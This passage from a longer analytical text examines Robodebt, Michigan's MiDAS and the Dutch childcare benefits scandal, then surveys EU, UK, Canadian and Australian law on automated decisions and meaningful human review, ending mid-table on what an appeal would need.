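Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid benefits. It began in 2015 as a budget measure and covered payments from the 2010-11 financial year onward, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the commission's summary of its report. A royal commission is Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry and can compel people to testify.

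The scheme compared records that covered different periods. Benefits for people who are unemployed or studying depend on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. If the records seemed to disagree and the department had no better evidence, its software divided the tax figure equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

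Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including those when the person earned nothing. Assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. Someone with an income of A$1,000 would be entitled to only A$200, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, even though the person owes nothing.

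Another person might earn A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claim benefit for 13 fortnights and report no income. This person does owe A$5,200. Both people earn the same amount over the year, so software that uses only annual income cannot distinguish between them.

*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the commission, explains that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Earnings are unlikely to be stable for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. The method was therefore least reliable for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of a year.

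### The missing check and the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch with a person's annual tax figure as a lead to investigate, and they could ask the employer for payslips before deciding whether the person owed anything. Under the scheme, the department instead wrote to the person, asking them to confirm or correct the figure. If they did not reply, or could not supply the details, the software could calculate a debt from an average of the annual figure.

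Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to claimants along with the work. Claimants had to disprove a debt that the department no longer had to prove, perhaps with payslips from a casual job five years earlier. In the theory section, the agency had a reason to ration reviews because it paid for each one. Under Robodebt, the department spent almost nothing on the inquiry because it left the work to claimants, many of whom were less able than an official to get records from an employer.

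Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the lower tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in many cases. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the software kept averaging other people's income. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview held by Australia's financial regulator, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government stopped raising debts solely on the basis of averaging almost three years later, in November 2019.

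### What the Royal Commission found

Catherine Holmes, the commissioner, delivered her report in July 2023. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, she writes that she had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became part of a government debt scheme. She was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public interest, and found it remarkable how little interest there seemed to have been in whether it was legal.

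In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quotes the royal commissioner's central finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She wrote that it "traumatised" people on the chance that they owed money. The inquiry also linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

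Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, while TRT World reports that the government recovered A$1.76 billion. TRT World's figure is more plausible as the amount demanded, because a 2020 settlement refunded only about A$720 million to people who had paid. Under the settlement, the government also dropped another A$400 million in demands and paid A$112 million in compensation, or A$280 each if shared among 400,000 people.

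The claimants went back to court after the commission found new evidence, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a court approved the settlement in June 2026 and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. About 125,000 people are due compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax and benefit income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. If all A$475 million goes to them, the average payment will be A$3,800. The lawsuit's funder has since taken a dispute over the payout to an appeals court, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

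### Fraud by default in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect and penalise fraud by people who had claimed unemployment benefit. According to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on all three systems in this section, the agency laid off a third of its staff when it adopted MiDAS, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Suspected fraud rose fivefold in a year, and the penalties the state collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year.

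In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", which are fixed chains of if-then rules. The court's earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, describes how a case passed through them.

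The software first compared the wages an employer reported for a quarter with the weeks in which the person claimed benefit. If the employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over 13 weeks, the same method Robodebt used over a longer period. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and claimed benefit for the last seven would appear to have hidden earnings in all seven.

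The agency then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the multiple-choice answers to the second question was "I needed the money". Anyone who chose it was guilty of fraud under the logic trees, even if they had denied any intention to deceive. Anyone who answered that another person had filed or reported for them was also guilty. People who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, were guilty by default.

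Many people had little chance of replying in time. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so some questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming and had no reason to check their online accounts. When the post office returned a letter, the software kept sending mail to the same address. A finding of fraud could cost the claimant the overpayment, a penalty of up to four times that amount, and interest of 1% a month. The agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

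Khadija Cole's file contains an example of averaged wages. The agency recorded that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 successive weeks. It demanded $362 back for each week, $4,706 in all, plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a court settlement while she was bankrupt, so her case is weak evidence of a false accusation. But casual workers hardly ever earn the same amount to the cent for 13 weeks, and an official who looked at the figures could have noticed that.

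### Officials who followed the computer's rules

Staff made some of the Michigan fraud findings themselves and could perform every step except generating the questionnaire. The court found that they used the same logic trees as the software. Gilman repeats the common claim that no human took part in the decisions, but that claim comes from allegations made early in the litigation, and later evidence does not support it.

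Michelle Davison's case shows how little human review could help. The agency posted a questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived. In December 2014 she phoned to say she was staying at a homeless shelter, but the agency did not send the questionnaire again. In January 2015 it found that she had committed fraud. An examiner swore that he had decided the case on the information available at the time and that his manager had approved the decision. Apparently neither of the two employees who handled her case asked whether she had received the questionnaire. Davison won her appeal in 2017.

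This weakness was partly deliberate. One of the contractors had recommended automation to change an agency culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. Some of that reluctance was probably a useful check, since the law required proof of intent, which the software could not establish.

### The 93% and the 44%

The best-known figure about MiDAS, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), is that the state found the system wrong 93% of the time. The figure comes from a review of part of the system's output, in which 20,965 of 22,427 cases were not fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later completed a larger review, which it described in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination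 cases* (2017).

| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, reported in December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Completed review, cases decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Completed review, cases referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 44% reversal rate is comparable with the 85% rate from the same review. Writers often compare it with the 93% rate, which comes from an earlier review. Across both groups in the completed review, the agency reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 cases, or 70%. If the first review covered only cases decided by computer, the agency reversed about 74% of the other computer-decided cases, a lower rate than in that early sample.

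A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency reported that most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. A claimant who was overpaid $1,000 owed $1,000 if it was a mistake and $5,000, before interest, if it was fraud.

The 44% is the more important figure for anyone who wants to rely on human review, because an investigator had received each of those cases and the agency still withdrew about 9,900 findings. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count that helps explain why. Of the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, the agency reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, it had originally averaged wages over a whole quarter, so staff had let the software's invented weekly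 earnings stand. In another 15%, the agency obtained new information after reaching the claimant, so a phone call before the decision might have prevented many of those findings.

The gap between 85% and 44% could arise even if having an investigator brought no benefit. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply. If 79% of the computer's cases and 20% of the investigators' cases were of that type, and reviewers reversed 30% of the remaining cases in both groups, the overall rates would be 85% and 44%, even though investigators were no more accurate than the computer on comparable cases. These shares are invented, and the published figures do not include the real ones.

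It is also unclear which cases belong in which group. During the litigation, the agency estimated that about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automatic, but its own review implies 64%. If a clerk entered a claimant's handwritten answers and the software then made the decision, the case might count as having human involvement under one definition but not another. The court refused to let the claimants sue as a class partly because human involvement varied so much from case to case.

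The harm is also hard to measure. Gilman gives the number of bankruptcies as more than a thousand in one place and over 11,000 in another. The agency's review covered 49,910 people, so the higher figure would mean that more than a fifth of them went bankrupt. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a state court approved in January 2024. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put the state's total liability, including a second settlement, at $75 million.

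### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 90% for low-income families. In 2013 the tax administration, which handled the benefit, began using a risk classification model to score applications. Officials examined high-scoring applications by hand, so this was a risk-flagging system.

Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high. Unlike DWP's employees, they knew when the software had rated a file as risky, so they risked counting the same evidence twice.

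One of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Separately, the tax administration kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them. Many accounts, including Gilman's, merge these into a single "dual nationality" factor. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the administration had processed nationality data unlawfully and had discriminated by using nationality to select applications. It later fined the administration €2.75 million.

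Gilman cites a finding that people of foreign descent were 3.52 times as likely as others to be flagged for suspected fraud. Like the British figures on benefit advances, this ratio does not show how often the suspicion was right in each group. Using nationality was discriminatory regardless, because it exposed honest applicants to extra scrutiny for not being Dutch.

Parents had to prove their innocence without being able to find out why they were under suspicion or which documents were missing. As many as 30,000 parents faced accusations and demands for repayment. Gilman reports that more than 1,600 children from affected families went into foster care, but the debts may not have caused every removal.

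In December 2020, a Dutch parliamentary committee published a report whose title is usually translated as *Unprecedented Injustice*. It blamed the legislature and the courts as well as ministers and tax officials, and found that they had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Gilman quotes parliamentary criticism of a "basic attitude of mistrust", based on an assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. The government resigned in January 2021.

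### Harm from the model and harm from the law

The model affected which parents an official looked at, but how much they had to repay depended on how the authorities applied the law. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax administration reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

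Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents pay €2,000, but they have receipts for only €1,500 of their share. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit would have been reduced in proportion to the €11,500 of proven costs, and they would have repaid about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have had to repay the full €10,000, about 24 times as much.

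If the model had not used nationality as an indicator, it would have sent fewer foreign parents to the officials, but any parent with a missing receipt would still have owed the full €10,000 once an official found the gap. A proportionate rule would have made the demands far less ruinous, though the same model would have selected parents in an equally discriminatory way. If 300 flagged families had the same gap in their receipts, the demands would have totalled €125,000 instead of €3 million.

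In 2014, officials investigating a childminding agency stopped the benefits of several hundred parents because they were its customers, not because a model had flagged them. Describing the whole affair as the work of an algorithm is therefore misleading. Gilman attributes most of the accusations to either administrative mistakes or discriminatory targeting by the algorithm, and a better model would have reduced only the targeting.

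### Whether referring uncertain cases would have caught the errors

None of the three systems used uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a person. Robodebt and MiDAS did not calculate a probability, so an agency could not have added a threshold for human review without first deciding which probability the software should estimate.

For Robodebt, the answer depends on this choice. The software's arithmetic was certain, since A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000, but the annual total could not show whether the person earned A$1,000 in a given fortnight. If half of the people with such records turned out to owe nothing, a calibrated score would have been 0.50 and the theory would have sent all of them to a reviewer. Calibrated scores would thus have caught most of the false debts, but they would have sent so many cases to officials that the scheme would have lost much of its appeal. The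 reviewers would also have needed payslips, because with only the annual total they would have been guessing too.

For MiDAS, the completed review suggests that a fraud finding made by the computer had about a 15% chance of being upheld. At that probability, the best answer is "no fraud". With the costs assigned to Leena's agency, software with accurate probabilities would send such a case to a reviewer if reviewers were perfect, or clear the claimant automatically if they erred in 5% of cases. It would not impose a penalty either way.

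But the agency did not have the 15% figure until 2017. Its records from 2014 labelled people who failed to reply as fraudsters because the rules classified them that way. A model trained on those records would have made errors with high confidence, which a confidence threshold does not catch. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also reports that, because of a fault in importing records, the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

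A simpler rule that software may not make an adverse decision because information is missing would have worked better in both places. An absent payslip, an unanswered questionnaire or a returned letter would then send the case to an official, as a blank register entry can in Leena's story. The official would also have to look for the missing information, because referral alone would have achieved little in Michigan, where staff applied the same rules as the software when claimants had not responded.

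Uncertainty-based referral would have helped least in the Netherlands. It would have changed which parents officials examined, and might have spared some foreign parents, but no routing rule could have corrected penalties that were out of proportion to the fault. A missing €500 receipt was often not in doubt, and the family would still have lost €10,000 if the software had correctly flagged the gap and an official had confirmed it.

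### What inquiries cannot show

Inquiries are good at finding out what happened inside an agency. The Australian government produced more than 958,000 documents for the Robodebt commission, which questioned 115 witnesses. This material, which few researchers could have obtained, allowed the commission to examine what officials knew and when. A statistical audit might have found the false debts, but it could not have shown how little interest officials took in their legality.

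Governments set up inquiries after something has gone visibly wrong. Studying only these cases is like reviewing only flagged claims, without a random control group. The three failures cannot show how often automated systems fail, because nobody has examined the systems that attracted no scandal. Some of those systems may work well, while others may wrong people who are too few, too poor or too isolated to attract attention.

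Because inquiries examine systems that have already failed, they provide weak evidence about causes. Human review was absent or ineffective in all three systems, but this doesn't establish that better review would have prevented the harm. If 60% of comparable systems had equally poor review, whether or not they failed, three failures picked without regard to review would all have it about one time in five. The case against the Michigan and Australian procedures is stronger than this calculation suggests, because investigators could trace individual false accusations to an averaged wage or an unanswered letter. Measuring how much difference a good reviewer makes in general requires trials and audits, including audits of systems that nobody has complained about.

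## Laws and judgments: what counts as human review and who is answerable

An examiner and his manager at Michigan's unemployment agency both approved the fraud finding against Michelle Davison, so the agency could have complied with a law that required only a human decision-maker. Legislators and courts in Europe and Canada have tried to require more than formal approval by a person. Australia has yet to pass a general law on the subject, although a royal commission there examined the failure of Robodebt in detail.

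### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, in principle prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The prohibition applies whether or not anyone complains. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law that also provides suitable safeguards. Tax and benefits agencies mostly need the third exception.

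In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) narrowed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to give agencies, which is to have an official sign every refusal. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

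The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ because it would not count as having made a decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

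The ruling depends on that factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Anyone applying it to a visa or benefits agency must first establish what officials there do with the software's output.

### Testing the reasoning on a visa or fraud flag

The British visa ratings would have been a borderline case. Officials granted nearly all the applications rated green but refused only about half of those rated red, so a green rating came closer than a red one to being the decision.

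How often officials follow the software's flags is also an imperfect test. Like the agreement rates in the experiments, this rate can be high because officials carefully reviewed accurate flags or because they deferred to poor ones. A court would learn more from how officials decide the files that the software wrongly flagged.

At DWP, employees who review requests for benefit advances do not see the model's score, so they cannot draw strongly on it. They know that some control has stopped the request, or that it is a random check. The model mainly affects who has to go through a review, and Article 22 would cover that effect only if it were significant enough.

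Benefits cases also differ from SCHUFA because the agency usually calculates the score and makes the decision itself. It can therefore explain both, which makes the court's argument about a gap in protection weaker. But the court's broad definition of a decision does not depend on two organisations being involved. In a document published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government reads the judgment to mean that a decision is automated if the outcome depends mainly on a computer-generated probability, even if a person makes the final decision.

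### The Dutch rules for tax flags

The judgment caused particular concern in the Netherlands, where the tax administration uses software to select returns for manual checks. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state's lawyer thought such selection was probably automated decision-making under Article 22. The government then asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Of the official documents described here, this one applies the judgment to casework in the most detail.

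The authority accepts that a flag is a decision and that it usually involves profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. For example, a rule that selects first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes is profiling, but a rule that selects everyone above a certain amount because a different tax rate applies is not, since it predicts nothing. Software that marks 1% of returns as risky also profiles the people who filed the other 99%.

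But in the authority's view, an ordinary check does not normally affect someone significantly, even if it takes time, delays the tax bill or makes an error more likely to be found. The authority takes a different view if the software flags the same person year after year, if the agency automatically stores the flag or shares it with other bodies, or if the flag alone triggers an unannounced home visit. By this standard, a one-day wait for a British advance would probably be acceptable. A Swedish parent whose flag led investigators to question the neighbours would have a stronger complaint, unless an official had first properly considered whether to investigate.

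The authority says human review is meaningful only if the official knows how the selection rule works, understands how it influences the decision and can judge whether this case should have been selected. This conflicts with a safeguard from the experiments, hiding the software's output from reviewers. Canada similarly keeps the visitor-visa rules from its officers. An agency could reconcile the two by training officials in how the rules work, hiding the flag until they have recorded a judgement, and then showing them why the case was flagged.

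The advice also creates grounds for referral other than uncertainty. Dutch agencies may make many financial decisions without hearing the person first if a later objection can undo all the harm. The software must therefore refer a surprising or relatively large demand for payment that is due soon and could force someone into irreversible steps, such as selling a car. In decision theory terms, the loss from an error varies with the claimant's income and savings. The authority also wants software to look for mistakes that hurt the citizen, which the German tax filter is poorly suited to do.

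Compliance seems patchy. Drouen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 86 public service organisations, received 36 complete replies, and held discussions with 11 organisations. All 11 checked their tools periodically, but they generally had not explicitly considered discrimination when developing and managing them. Many said that a flag did not affect how an official then handled the file, but the experiments give reason to doubt this. Some were still working out which tools they used. These findings are tentative because the response was low, and the researchers did not examine the tools in operation. In August 2025 the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the tax administration to submit a plan for testing its selection tools by 1 December (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025).

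### Advisers with the power to overrule

Austrian courts have applied SCHUFA to a tool that sorts jobseekers into categories. The country's Supreme Administrative Court ruled on the tool two weeks after the European judgment (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025). It overturned an earlier decision and ordered a fresh review. In September 2025 the lower court found that the tool did not breach the GDPR, because employment advisers kept full authority to decide (Eurofound, *Austrian court (BVwG) rules public employment service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR*, 2025). Advisers also had to record any disagreement with a jobseeker over the assessment, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints (PPC Land, *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*).

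These protections are useful, but it is easier to prove that advisers may overrule a tool than that they do. If the tool put 100 of 1,000 jobseekers in the wrong category and advisers corrected five, the advisers would still have full authority to overrule it. The Supreme Administrative Court's wording concerns what people actually do. In June 2026 the court repeated that profiling is itself a decision if it decisively guides what someone else then does (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

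### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves and imposes its strictest general duties on "high-risk" uses. These include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. They also include helping to examine visa, asylum and residence applications, and assessing the risk that a traveller poses. The wording on benefits does not mention fraud, but flagging a benefit claim for fraud is probably a high-risk use because the flag can determine whether the agency pays.

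Tax assessment is not on the list. According to the Act's preamble, systems that tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools. A German tax filter would therefore probably not be subject to these duties, even if it used machine learning. The Dutch childcare model probably would have been, because it scored applications for a benefit, even though a tax administration ran it.

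A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk and performs only a limited task, such as preparatory work for an assessment. This exception never applies if the system profiles people. Software that sorts visa applications by whether a document is missing could therefore be exempt, but software that sorts them by how often people with similar travel histories got visas could not, even if an officer decided every case.

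The Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, which its definition of AI excludes. It would not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt.

Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias and override the output. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties require much more than a reviewer's signature, but an agency can fulfil them without measuring how many of the software's mistakes its reviewers catch. Making reviewers aware of the risks may also achieve little. In the European Commission's own hiring and lending experiment, the advice still influenced professionals' choices after they were warned that it might discriminate.

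None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to the listed uses, including benefits and migration, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

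### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

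The new law generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects if the agency gives people information about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. If a decision uses sensitive data, such as a claimant's health records, the agency also needs either explicit consent or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the change as replacing a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026).

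The Act does not say how much human involvement is meaningful. The regulator published draft guidance for consultation on 31 March 2026, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). ICO's accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the regulator's position for employers as requiring a person who has the authority to change the outcome and can use it before the decision takes effect. If the same holds for benefits, a decision is still automated when an appeal officer reads the file only after payments have stopped, although the appeal is a safeguard.

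Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring whether a given kind of case has meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to set a high standard, such as access to the full file and time to read it, or to declare that a brief look at a screen is enough.

The same Act sets a weak test for the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The Michigan fraud findings that staff approved would not count as entirely automated under that test.

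### Canada's impact levels and the Vavilov standard

Some of these arguments do not arise under Canada's federal rules, because the rules do not depend on how much a person contributed. They apply to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets requirements according to four impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that these run from little to very high impact, and that systems at level 2 or above need a peer review.

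At levels 1 and 2, software may make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels 3 and 4, people must intervene at specified points and make the final decision. The immigration department's visitor-visa tool is at level 2, so the directive does not require an officer to make each refusal.

The department rated the tool's effect on rights as small because the tool cannot refuse anyone, but that low rating helps keep the system at a level where the directive would allow software to refuse people. Departments must update the assessment when a system's functions change, and a tool that could refuse applicants ought to score higher, but the department would again answer the questions itself.

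The courts provide a separate check. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto whose parents were later exposed as Russian spies. The Supreme Court found her reading of the law unreasonable. It held that judges should normally ask whether an official's reasoning is coherent and justified by the facts and the law. The reasons must address the person's main arguments, and must be fuller when the consequences are severe. Judges should not supply a justification that the official failed to give.

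Under this standard, an officer cannot defend a refusal by pointing to a risk score, because a score does not show whether this applicant has, for example, a job to return to. The standard is less useful for challenging the routing itself. An officer who opened a file because of a flag may still write a coherent refusal, and the court will usually see only what the officer wrote. The standard also helps one applicant at a time, so if 1,000 people receive the same stock paragraph and ten of them go to court, the other 990 refusals stand.

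### Australia after Robodebt

The Australian government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Two recommendations concerned a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit those decisions. Three years later, there is no framework and no firm date for one.

For now, Australia relies on scattered provisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) identified 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and others without. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, treats a decision by an authorised computer program as a decision by the head of the department, who is therefore legally responsible even if no one has read the file.

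Without such a provision, an agency may be able to disown what its software produces. In *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive interest on his debt. Most of the appeal judges held that the tax office had made no decision to waive it, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

Australia's public consultation on a general framework for automated decision-making ended in January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to develop one, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Automation is going ahead in the meantime. Santow and Sacher (2026) criticise a bill that would allow automated decisions in the national disability insurance scheme with few safeguards, and they want it to specify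 which decisions are safe to automate.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) says would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review across federal services. The bill is unlikely to pass. *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), an article reproduced by Chaney, reports that the government probably won't support the bill because the government is developing its own safeguards.

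### Whether human oversight protects anyone

Nearly all these laws treat a capable human reviewer as a protection. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies from various countries. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they are poor at judging when software is wrong and their corrections often make decisions less accurate or less fair. He also argues that the requirement does harm by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed software. An official who promises that "a human always decides" can deflect questions about whether the agency should use the software at all.

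In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator, however, protects the technology's reputation rather than a driver. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the early blame fell on the control room staff, although an indicator light had led them to think that an open valve was closed. A benefits reviewer with 13 minutes for each file and a misleading flag is in a similar position.

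Both arguments have good replies. Green's first argument is too strong as a general claim, since child-protection teams with a risk score made better decisions than teams without one, and probably better than the software alone. A person can also phone an employer, which is the only way some errors will come to light. The human signature has legal value too. Canadian judges could set aside refusals because an officer had given reasons they could examine. If a legislature simply repealed its oversight rules, claimants would face the same flawed software with nobody to correct it.

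Despite Elish's argument, reviewers sometimes deserve blame. The Michigan staff could have phoned Davison to ask whether she had received the questionnaire. If officials never had to answer for such omissions, they would have less reason to be careful. It seems fairer to hold reviewers responsible in proportion to the time, information and authority they had.

Green would still allow human review, but before an agency deploys an algorithm, he wants it to justify using one for that particular decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the justification and evidence, and could reject the proposal. The child-protection teams could probably have met this requirement, so their success doesn't count against it. The dispute is over whether the law should treat human review as a safeguard before anyone has tested it. The experiments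 and the Michigan reversals support Green on this point, because they show that review can fail badly without the agency noticing.

An agency could run such a test with closed cases. Suppose it gives reviewers 1,000 flagged files, of which a careful panel has found 200 wrongly flagged. If the reviewers clear 120 of the 200, they catch 60% of the wrong flags, with a margin of error of about seven points. If the test had only 20 wrong flags and the reviewers caught 60% of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The agency should also count how many of the 800 correct flags the reviewers wrongly cleared, and set the pass mark before it sees the results.

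The main objection to this proposal is cost. A small agency may not have 1,000 suitable files, and nobody demanded such proof of the paper system that the software replaces. Reviewers may also work more carefully during a test than they normally do. These objections don't make untested review any safer, but they are reasons to repeat the test on live cases and to let small agencies share results.

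### One wrong refusal and four people

In the version of Leena's case where her employer recorded a false resignation, her claim gets a risk score of 0.85, above the agency's threshold of 0.80, and goes to a reviewer. He sees the register entry, doesn't phone anyone and refuses the claim.

The reviewer is responsible for not making the call. How much blame he deserves depends on whether he had time to make it, whether he knew that employers sometimes file false entries, and whether his manager would have criticised him for missing his target.

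The head of the analytics unit, who owns the model, did not handle Leena's claim. But if an audit had shown that 60 of 400 flags based on a recorded resignation were wrong, she should have corrected the model or warned the reviewers. She is responsible for what she knew about claims of this kind, or should have learned from testing.

The person who set the threshold is responsible for how many errors occur rather than for this particular one. Suppose the threshold of 0.80 flags 600 claimants a week, with an average score of 0.88. If the scores are calibrated, 72 of these claimants are eligible, and reviewers who err in 5% of cases will wrongly refuse three or four of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 might flag another 900 claimants with an average score of 0.70. Of these, 270 would be eligible, and reviewers would wrongly refuse 13 or 14 of them each week. The official who lowers the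 threshold can predict roughly how many more people will be wrongly refused, though nobody can predict who they will be.

The minister sets or accepts the savings target and the staffing that determine how long each review takes. He answers to parliament for these choices and for continuing to use the system after warnings, but he can't reasonably be expected to know about Leena's file.

The law usually addresses only the outcome of a decision. A tribunal can award Leena her benefit without considering the software's threshold, and the software will go on flagging people like her, as Robodebt continued after individual claimants had won. British law lets a computer make many benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, but it does not require that officer to justify a threshold. Canada comes closest to naming someone who is answerable. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's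 *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, would make the senior official in charge of the programme responsible for the system's impact assessment. A small further step would be to require that official to sign each change of threshold, with the expected number of wrong refusals beside the signature.

### What an appeal would need

Leena can win by proving that her employer dismissed her. To show that the agency's procedure was at fault as well, she or the tribunal would need these records:

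| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Each fact the software used, with its source and date | that the false entry came from her former employer |
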